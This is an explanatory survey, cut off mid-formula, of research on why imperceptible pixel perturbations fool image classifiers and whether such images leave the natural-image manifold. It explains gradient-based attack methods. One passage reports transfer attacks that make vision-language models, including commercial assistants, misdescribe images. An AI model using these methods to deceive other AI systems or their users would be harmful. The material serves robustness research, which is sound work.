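# Off-manifold adversarial examples: whether imperceptibly perturbed images leave the space of natural images, and whether they are fair tests

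## How small pixel changes fool a classifier, and what the data manifold is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, when the classifier labelled the original correctly. The best-known examples are images. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "ostrich". For most deep neural networks that classify images, an attacker can find a change too faint for a person to notice that makes the network return a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known this since 2013 and still disagree about the cause.

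Pictures of real things make up a very small and orderly part of all the pictures a grid of pixels could show, and a classifier's training examples all come from that part. A common explanation of why small pixel changes fool the classifier is that they move a picture slightly outside this part, where training did not determine what the label should be. If so, such pictures may not be a fair way to judge a classifier, since an ordinary camera would hardly ever produce one.

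### The 2013 experiments

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept the weights of a trained network fixed and adjusted the picture instead.

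Given a picture x and a wrong label l that they picked in advance, they looked for the perturbation δ, meaning the difference between the changed picture and the original, that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of pixel values in the picture, and ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary geometric length of the perturbation. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, the ends of the brightness scale. The problem is to find the legal picture nearest to x that f labels l. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they instead minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), where the constant c sets how heavily a large change counts relative to missing the target label, and searched over c for a solution that f labels l.

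One of their test cases was AlexNet, then the best-known network for sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. They printed a random selection of photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, each beside a perturbed copy that looks the same. AlexNet labelled every copy "ostrich". Across 64 such examples, pixel values typically changed by about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied.

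Their most telling comparison used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. They then added Gaussian noise (an independent random amount for each pixel) with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. A person can hardly read the resulting digits, but accuracy on them was still 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, closer in size to the adversarial changes, had almost no effect, and two of the small networks made no errors on their training digits. The damage therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of a change rather than its size.

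The directions also carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves that shared no images and trained networks on each. They took perturbations computed against a network from one half, enlarged them to a typical size of 0.1, and fed the resulting digits to a network from the other half, which got 43% of them wrong. With random noise of the same size, it got only 2.7% wrong. The accidents of one training run therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

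### Measuring and searching for small changes

A picture with n pixel values is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in n-dimensional space, and n is called the ambient dimension. It is 784 for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a picture from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of colour images, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each) and 150,528 for a colour photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. A perturbation moves the picture from one point to another, and the attacker looks for a short move that crosses the boundary.

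Deciding whether a perturbation is "short" requires a norm, a rule for measuring length. The L2 norm, used in the 2013 problem, is the straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others change. Most later work fixes a perturbation budget ε in one of these norms and tests whether any δ within it changes the classifier's answer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give 8/255 in the L-infinity norm as the most common choice for CIFAR. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

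The L-infinity norm came into use partly because of an argument about precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to smaller changes. A change that is tiny for each pixel can still be substantial in total. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image move by 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.7, and for a 224 by 224 photograph it is about 12. The central idea of their linear explanation is that many small changes can add up to a large change in the output.

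Attackers usually search inside the budget by projected gradient ascent. They compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel value would affect the loss, and move every value a little in the direction that raises the loss. Then they project the result by resetting any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range, to the nearest limit. They repeat these steps many times. For example, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 100 rounds of a refined version in their basic test. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes only one step, of the full size ε.

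The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. In adversarial training the network trains on adversarial examples that carry the label of the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST with a generous budget of 0.25, which they defended on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though against their own single-step attack, and the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size was close to useless, leaving the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Current versions state the task as a nested problem:

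minimise over the weights θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. The attacker's search is the maximisation inside the brackets, and ordinary training is the minimisation outside them.

Robust accuracy, which measures how well a defence works, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that no perturbation within the budget can turn into an error. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

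### How current models fare

An ordinary classifier has essentially no robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested one that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy considerably but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for the 8/255 limit on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, with entries from 2018 to 2024. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28% and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training. On ImageNet, with half that limit, the mean robust accuracy of 30 models is 46.69%.

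Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, have the same weakness. LLaVA is an open model of this kind that processes pictures with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Malik and colleagues found that its average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures fell from 54.55% on unaltered images to 12.48% under attack at 8/255, and to zero under a stronger combination of attacks at the same budget. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attempted a harder attack on the newer open model Qwen3-VL. They counted a success only if the model said that an object they had chosen was the main one in the picture, confirmed that it was there, and denied that the real object was. They succeeded for 38.2% of image pairs at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255.

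Those attackers could read the model's weights. The weights of closed commercial models aren't available, so attackers have to compute perturbations on open networks and rely on them carrying over, as the MNIST experiment first showed they can. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates between 70% and 97% against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at twice the usual budget. In November 2026, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, raised the success rate of the strongest such attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by 4.4 percentage points by choosing a better starting point for the search.

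### The data manifold and the informal argument

If a handwritten 7 on a 28-by-28 grid can only shift sideways, shift up or down, turn, and thicken, then four numbers determine the whole picture. As those numbers change, the picture traces out a curved four-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of all possible pictures. This kind of surface is called a manifold. A manifold can have any number of dimensions, and a small enough patch of it looks flat. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface on or near which natural images are supposed to lie.

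The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent ways an image can vary while staying on the surface. For the toy 7, k is 4. The codimension, n minus k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface, which is 780 for the toy 7. Real handwriting varies in more than four ways, and photographs vary in more ways than handwriting, but published estimates of k for image collections are still far smaller than n.

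Distance in pixel space is a poor guide to whether a picture has left the manifold. Shifting a sharp-edged vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from ink to blank and another 20 from blank to ink, a change with an L2 length of √40, or about 6.3. The adversarial changes on MNIST in 2013 had a length of roughly 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7. A picture of a 7 can therefore move far in pixel space and remain an ordinary 7, while a much shorter move in another direction would take it off the manifold.

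A surface only marks where images can be. Describing how common they are requires a probability distribution. Its support is the set of images to which it gives any probability, and its density at an image is the probability per unit of volume near that image. The informal argument for the off-manifold explanation has four steps.

1. Natural images fill only a thin part of image space, because k is far smaller than n.
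2. All the training examples lie in that part, so training shapes the classifier's output there and nowhere else.
3. A small perturbation chosen without regard to that part will leave it, since almost every direction leads away.
4. Away from it no training example constrains the output, so a wrong label may lie very close to a right one.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of the off-manifold explanation. They compared trained classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because the classifiers work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. However, they attributed adversarial examples mainly to the classifiers' linearity.

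A perturbation in a uniformly random direction points mostly away from the manifold. On average, only a fraction k/n of its squared length lies along the manifold, which for the toy 7 is 4/784, or about half of one per cent. But an attacker's perturbation follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. If the classifier responds mainly to features that vary among real images, the gradient may lie along the manifold much more than k/n would suggest. Whether it does has to be measured, because the dimensions alone don't determine the gradient's direction.

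Random noise is a problem for the claim that training leaves the output unconstrained off the manifold. Noise leaves the manifold just as surely as an attack does, yet noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in small networks that adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 fooled every time. So in most directions the output changes little, even where no training example constrains it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the output changes quickly in some directions, which are rare among random ones but easy to find with the gradient.

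### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Writers who call an image off-manifold may mean that it has zero probability under the data distribution, that it has low density, or that it is unlike anything in the training set. Changing a single background pixel can give an image one of these properties without giving it all three.

Suppose someone photographs handwritten digits on grey card, with lighting and a camera so steady that the top left pixel has the value 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, in every picture the set-up can produce. An attacker raises that pixel to 136 and changes nothing else. The new picture has zero probability, so it is outside the support. It would also be outside if the pixel were 129, because a picture is either in the support or not, however small the change.

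If the camera has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one step, a value of 136 becomes possible, so the same picture is now inside the support. Its density is still only e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴, times that of the original, so it remains off-manifold in the sense of low density. With a noisier camera, whose standard deviation is eight steps, the same picture has e^(−1/2), or about 0.6, times the density of the original and is unremarkable.

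It is harder to say whether the changed copy resembles the training data, because the answer depends on the measure. If the original was a training picture, the copy lies at an L2 distance of 8/255, about 0.03, from it. Two different people's 7s lie several units apart, so the copy is closer to the training set than a new photograph is likely to be. But its corner pixel is unlike that of any training picture. A picture can differ from the training data in this way and still belong to the distribution. For example, if one card in a million has a dark speck in that corner, 60,000 training photographs will most likely include no specked cards.

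The corner pixel also shows what "unconstrained" means. In a linear classifier, the pixel contributes w × v to the score for a class, where v is its value and w its weight, and the score also includes a constant b. If v never varies in training, raising w and lowering b to match leaves every output on the training set unchanged. Because the data cannot determine w, it depends on its random starting value, or on a penalty on large weights if training uses one, and this determines how far the score moves when the pixel changes to 136. Camera noise in the training pictures would provide some evidence about w, and a noisier camera would provide more. Whether a classifier is unconstrained off the manifold therefore depends on what its finite training set happened to contain. Zero probability and low density are rough proxies for this, since the specked card is inside the support and the classifier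 is no better prepared for it.

The meaning of "manifold" has also changed. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold, they meant the manifold "represented by the network", the shape of its mapping from inputs to outputs. Their point was that sampling at random around an image will rarely hit a pocket. This description is easily mistaken for the first statement of the off-manifold view, but their closing discussion comes closer to that view. There they suggested that adversarial images may have extremely low probability, and so almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to practically every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They said they did not know how often such images occur.

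Malik and colleagues use "manifold" for a third object, CLIP's "semantic manifold", which they say perturbed images leave. As evidence, they measured the numbers CLIP computes from an image and found that adding noise shifts them much further for perturbed images than for clean ones. These measurements locate the perturbed image in the network's internal space but not in pixel space, because a network can also assign strange internal values to an ordinary photograph.

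## The view that perturbed images leave the manifold, where the classifier is unconstrained

On the off-manifold view, an enormous number of directions in image space are like the corner pixel that never varies, in that the training data do not determine the classifier's weights along them. An attacker who combines these directions needs only a tiny change in each. Researchers have proposed several ways training could cause this, the simplest of which involves only a linear classifier.

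### Weights that training never changes

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image x the score w · x + b and labels it "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a training image xᵢ, that direction is a multiple of xᵢ, because the loss on xᵢ depends on w only through w · xᵢ. Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of training images to w.

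Now suppose that all images lie in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin. Any linear combination of them lies there too, so training changes only w∥, the part of w along the subspace. The perpendicular part, w⊥, keeps its initial value. Since w⊥ · x = 0 for every image x in the subspace, w⊥ has no effect on accuracy, even on new images.

The perpendicular component w⊥ does affect how close the boundary is, because an image with score s lies at a distance s/‖w‖ from it. Suppose the score is 1, w∥ has length 0.1 and w⊥ has length 1. A perturbation confined to the subspace changes the score only through w∥, so it must have a length of 1/0.1 = 10 to reach the boundary. An unrestricted perturbation can reach it with a length of only 1/√(0.1² + 1²), or about 1. A length of 1 for w⊥ is realistic because training commonly starts with each weight drawn at random with variance 1/n. This gives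 w a length of about 1, nearly all of it perpendicular to the subspace when k is much smaller than n.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would multiply w⊥ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both ordinary values, 50,000 steps reduce the length of w⊥ from 1 to about 0.08. The distance to the boundary then grows from 1 unit to 7.7. So if leftover starting weights were the main cause of adversarial examples, ordinary weight decay should remove most of these examples.

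There is little sign that weight decay makes networks more robust to adversarial examples. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy curves kept crossing, so no amount of weight decay was clearly the best. They were testing the linear explanation and used a weak, single-step attack, but a large benefit should still have been visible.

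### Tilting the boundary along directions of low variance

Real images vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few directions are empty in the strict sense of the derivation, but many are nearly empty. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%.

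Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already worked out what a classifier can do with the nearly empty directions. Imagine a flat boundary standing between two classes, and tilt it towards a direction in which the images hardly vary. The boundary swings close to the images, but few images change sides, because hardly any extend far enough in that direction. For normally distributed data, the share of images whose label changes when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

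(1/π) × [ arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁) ],

where r is the standard deviation along the tilting direction divided by the standard deviation across the untilted boundary. In their example r is 1/1000, and the tilt goes from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the images change label. If the untilted boundary squarely faces the line between the two class averages, the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, so it shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

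Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilting to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Regularisation controls how many training errors the classifier accepts in exchange for a wider gap. With strong regularisation, the weight vector lay within about 4 degrees of the line between the average 3 and the average 7, and fooling the classifier took a visible change. With weak regularisation, the angle was 83 degrees, the weight vector lay mostly along directions in which the images vary little, and the perturbations were smaller and looked like random noise. Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

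Rescaling the data made the effect extreme. With each pixel rescaled by its own variability, altering pixels at the edge of the picture, away from the digit, could change the label. With every direction rescaled to equal variance, a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough, because rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none. That classifier still labelled 98.5% of new digits correctly.

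Their support vector machines never tilted along directions with no variance, because there is nothing to overfit along them. Tilting and leftover starting weights therefore involve different directions, although in practice the distinction is not sharp. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent multiplies the error in a weight by 1 − ηv at each step, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance along that weight's direction. If η is 1 and v is one millionth, 10,000 steps remove only 1% of the error, so the weight stays almost untrained. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) builds on this problem, known as ill-conditioning, and defines on-manifold and off-manifold directions by their variance.

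Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same tilting, but they did not test this. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with how well these networks label new images. Among the support vector machines trained on the original pixel values, those with the strongest tilting made more errors on new digits. But after rescaling, the tilting was stronger still and the errors were slightly fewer, so a strong tilt is not necessarily a sign of overfitting.

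### The room around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, considered the tube of all points within a distance ε of the data manifold. A classifier must classify every point in the tube correctly to have no adversarial examples within the budget ε. The tube has all n dimensions of the input space, even though the manifold at its centre has only k.

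Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that high codimension makes it hard for a classifier to learn the correct label throughout the tube around a manifold. If the manifold is flat and the tube has radius ε, the share of the tube's volume within ε/2 of the centre is (1/2)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where n − k is the codimension. For the toy handwritten 7, whose codimension is 780, that share is about 10⁻²³⁵. The training examples all lie at the centre, while almost all the volume is near the outer surface. A classifier can therefore label every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong at many points in the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, in some simple settings, training on points in small balls around the training examples takes unrealistic amounts of data to prevent these errors.

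The shape of the tube depends on the norm, and no single boundary can be best for every norm. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 2. The best boundary for the L2 norm stays 0.5 away from both spheres. In 10,000 dimensions, their formula puts the best boundary for the L-infinity norm within an L2 distance of 0.017 of the inner sphere. A classifier that has learned to classify correctly within an L-infinity budget may therefore remain vulnerable to small L2 perturbations.

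However, high codimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the closest training image. Suppose that every possible image has a training image of its own class within a distance r, and that images of different classes are at least D apart. After a perturbation of length ε, the image is at most r + ε from a training image of the right class and at least D − ε from any of the wrong class. The label stays correct as long as r + 2ε is less than D, and this condition does not involve n or the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a guarantee of this kind, in which the amount of data needed grows with k instead of n. The off-manifold view therefore needs an account of why trained networks do not label images sensibly away from the data, as the nearest-neighbour rule does.

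### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that a classifier's decision boundary runs close to the image manifold. In their model, the manifold is like a horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with patches of cat and dog images scattered across it. The boundary is another nearly horizontal sheet, rather than a set of vertical walls between the patches, and it dips just below the cats and rises just above the dogs. The classifier therefore labels points a short way beneath each cat image as "dog", and moving a cat image straight down through the boundary turns it into an adversarial example.

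They divide training into two phases. The boundary starts in a random position and first moves quickly towards the manifold, pushed by corrections for misclassified images on either side of the boundary. It then slowly develops shallow dimples around groups of images until each group is on the correct side. A score that changes steeply in the vertical direction makes the second phase easier, because a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer. It also shortens the distance to a wrong answer.

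Small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions, or on a flat sheet in three, produced boundaries of this kind. Nobody can see the boundary in high dimensions, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from CIFAR-10 test images as a large network trained. As they expected, the distance fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. But it was already small at the start, which they attributed to the high dimension of the space.

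Their main measurements compare attacks along the manifold with attacks away from it. To approximate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Varying the k numbers slightly shows which directions lie along the manifold near a given image. They then ran an ordinary gradient attack, a version that discarded the on-manifold part of each step, and a version that discarded the off-manifold part. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations that changed the label. The last column, calculated from n and k, gives the ratio expected if the gradient pointed in a random direction.

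| Data | k | Unrestricted | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Removing the on-manifold part of the attack barely lengthens the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, but removing the off-manifold part makes it about four to six times longer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the on-manifold perturbations also made visual sense. For example, one began to open the loops of an 8 to make it a 2.

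The last column gives a baseline for these ratios. A random direction has on average k/n of its squared length along the manifold, and so about √(k/n) of its length, which is 1.2% for k = 20 and n = 150,528. If the gradient lies along the manifold only as much as a random direction does, an attack confined to the manifold has to be √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one, over distances so short that the score changes almost linearly.

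The measured ratios are close to that value for ImageNet, somewhat above it for CIFAR-10 and well below it for MNIST. These classifiers were therefore about as sensitive to each direction along the approximate manifold as to each direction away from it, and the off-manifold directions mattered more because there were so many of them. This gives little support to the idea that training creates especially steep slopes away from the manifold. It does support the weaker claim that training fails to flatten those slopes, since a classifier that ignored off-manifold directions would have a ratio of 1.

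Two details make the ImageNet result harder to interpret. The autoencoder's reconstructions lay on average 38.8 from the original photographs, about 260 times the length of the perturbations under study, so the approximate manifold only roughly matches the real one. The successful on-manifold perturbations were also invisible, since a length of 0.849 spread over 150,528 pixel values changes each by about half a brightness step. If the autoencoder's directions do follow the manifold, then imperceptible adversarial examples exist along it too. A 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude from it that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

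### Theorems for networks trained on low-dimensional data

Melamed and colleagues extended the linear derivation to networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of the pixel values if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They assumed that the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace and that training changes only the first layer of weights. The perpendicular parts of those weights again stay at their random starting values. With high probability, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace then has a length of at least

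√( a(n − k) / 2n ),

where a is the share of hidden neurons active for the image. If half of them are active and k is much smaller than n, the bound is about 0.5, however large n becomes. The length of a typical image grows with √n, so the perturbation needed becomes small in comparison with the image.

They also proved that a label changes nearby, which a steep gradient at one point does not guarantee, and that moving along a single direction changes the label of every image in the subspace. The proof requires the codimension to be more than 32 times the number of hidden neurons, multiplied by a logarithm. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that limits the network to roughly 200 hidden neurons.

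They also tested the cause directly by projecting MNIST onto 32 dimensions, so that the digits lay in a flat subspace, and training three-layer networks from smaller and smaller starting weights. As the starting weights shrank, the perturbation needed to change a label grew for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but hardly changed for attacks within it. In this setting, leftover starting weights clearly cause much of the vulnerability.

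Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover off-manifold weights matter in general. With the usual losses, the learned weights keep growing throughout training, while the leftover ones stay the same size and eventually stop mattering. They propose another source of off-manifold weights, whose effect persists. In their model the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small, fixed displacement perpendicular to the subspace that holds the useful information. Training uses these displacements as extra constants, much as it can use a corner pixel that never varies in place of the constant b. The resulting weights are harmless on real data, but an attacker can exploit them.

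The off-manifold perturbation needed in their model shrinks towards zero in the L-infinity norm as the codimension grows, but not in the L2 norm. In L2, their bound for on-manifold perturbations is comparable or slightly smaller. Part of the L-infinity result arises because a perturbation of fixed L2 length changes each pixel less when it is spread over more pixels. On-manifold perturbations also shrank in the L-infinity norm in their simulations. Networks trained from small initial weights or with weight decay remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks, which is consistent with the weak effect of weight decay that Li and colleagues found on MNIST.

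Haldar and colleagues then tested something close to the corner-pixel example on a larger scale. They surrounded MNIST digits with a border of constant mid-grey pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. As the border grew wider, smaller L2 perturbations could fool the network, until the effect levelled off. This is some of the best evidence for the off-manifold view, because the bordered images differ from the originals only by pixels that are the same in every image.

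Their test with photographs is less clear. They trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. As the resolution rose, the networks became more vulnerable, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. But they measured the attacks in the L-infinity norm, and a fixed budget in that norm allows an L2 length five times greater at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged their 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, as the perturbation needed per pixel stayed about the same. They had added a little random noise to every pixel, which gave every direction some variance, and this may be why the extra dimensions did not make the classifier more vulnerable.

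Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested a range of network designs and image sizes and consistently found that adversarial examples were easier to construct in higher dimensions. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Why random noise does so little harm

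Random noise moves an image off the manifold about as much as an attack does. On the approximate ImageNet manifold of Shamir and colleagues, about 15% of the length of random noise lies along the manifold, compared with about 18% for an attack. Since noise of the same size seldom changes a classifier's answer, leaving the manifold is not enough to cause the error.

Tanay and Griffin reply that the boundary lies close to the image in a particular direction, and that a random perturbation in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to point that way. In the linear example, a perturbation of length 1 in the best direction lowers the score by about 1, while a random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by only 1/√n, or about 0.003 for the photograph. Noise would have to be about 388 times longer to have a comparable effect. For MNIST, √n is 28, and in the 2013 experiments the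 noise that made classifiers misclassify about half of the digits was roughly 17 times larger than the adversarial perturbations that made them misclassify all of them.

This reply answers the objection, but a classifier whose steep directions all lay along the manifold would be just as insensitive to noise. The noise results therefore don't show whether the dangerous directions lie on or off the manifold, and the case for the view has to rest on measurements such as those of Shamir and colleagues.

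Training with noise is a more informative test. If every training image carries fresh random noise, the training data vary in every direction, and training should shrink the off-manifold weights. Shamir and colleagues likewise expect noise to deepen the dimples. Noise training failed in the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, but this is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. They allowed perturbations of 0.25 per pixel, which can reach an L2 length of 7, nearly twice the 3.68 that Shamir and colleagues needed when they stayed on the manifold. An attack that large could fool even a classifier with no off-manifold weakness. A fair test would keep perturbations well below the on-manifold distance.

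### Why a perturbation can fool several networks

Leftover starting weights cannot explain why perturbations carry over from one network to another. If two linear classifiers learn the same w∥ but start from different random weights, their perpendicular parts are almost at right angles. In the numerical example, the perturbation that takes the first classifier's score from 1 to 0 takes the second's only to about 0.99. But the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues often carried over even between networks that shared no training images.

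Transfer between networks is easier to explain if the data determine the off-manifold directions in which a network is vulnerable. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, the vulnerable direction is a sum of the cluster displacements, each with the sign of its class, so any network trained on the same clusters should have nearly the same weakness. Shamir and colleagues said transfer was the main problem their model left open, and hoped that the shared shape of the image manifold would explain it.

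Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, turned that hope into a theorem. They treat a two-class network as the product of two functions. One reflects what the network has learned about the classes, and is positive near images of one class and negative near images of the other. The second reflects what it has learned about the shape of the data, and equals

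(r − d) / (r + d),

where d is the distance from the input to the learned shape and r is a constant. On the shape this factor is 1, at a distance r it is 0, and further out it is negative, which reverses the network's answer. Two networks that have learned similar shapes will reverse their answers in similar places, even if one of them is poor at telling the classes apart. Chen and Liu proved that off-manifold adversarial examples can transfer from an inaccurate network in this way, which matches earlier experiments. They also related the existence of transferable examples to the curvature of the manifold.

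The second factor is the weak point because it depends only on distance. If the learned shape is close to the true manifold, random noise of length slightly more than r should reverse the answer as reliably as an attack does, but in real networks it doesn't. The theorem shows that attacks could transfer between networks because the networks have learned a similar shape for the data, but this result depends largely on the form the theorem assumes for the networks.

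Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, take nearly the opposite position. They hold that different networks' boundaries partly agree near the manifold but diverge farther from it, so the off-manifold part of a perturbation is specific to the network that produced it and hinders transfer to other networks. When they suppressed what they regard as that part, ten existing attacks transferred better. This supports their view only indirectly, because they usually used simple image-processing operations as a stand-in for the manifold, and better transfer does not show how far the perturbations lay from it.

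Their claim is what we would expect from the leftover-weights mechanism, but it conflicts with Chen and Liu's explanation of transfer. Both could be partly right if the classifier's response is set by the accidents of one training run in some off-manifold directions and by the training images in others. Only the directions set by the training images could help explain transfer, and in those the classifier is not truly unconstrained.

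## The view that nearby errors follow from ordinary error and high dimension

The explanations in the previous section all attribute adversarial examples to how a classifier behaves away from its data. On a rival view, they can arise even if the attacker never leaves the data. No trained classifier is perfect, and in a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can lie close to almost every point that the classifier gets right. If this is true of natural images, an attacker who changes a photograph slightly and gets a wrong label has found an ordinary error, one that a large enough test set would contain.

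### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task whose data manifold is known exactly. Each data point is a list of 500 numbers, drawn uniformly at random from one of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then attacked it by projected gradient ascent, rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after every step, so that the altered point stayed on its own sphere, kept its correct label and was exactly as probable as the original. The attack still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on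 average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same design with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the α's depend on the learned weights. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data every α ended up in this range, and there were no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 were outside it, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can push the point towards the directions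 with the worst coefficients, where they no longer cancel.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier mislabels. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

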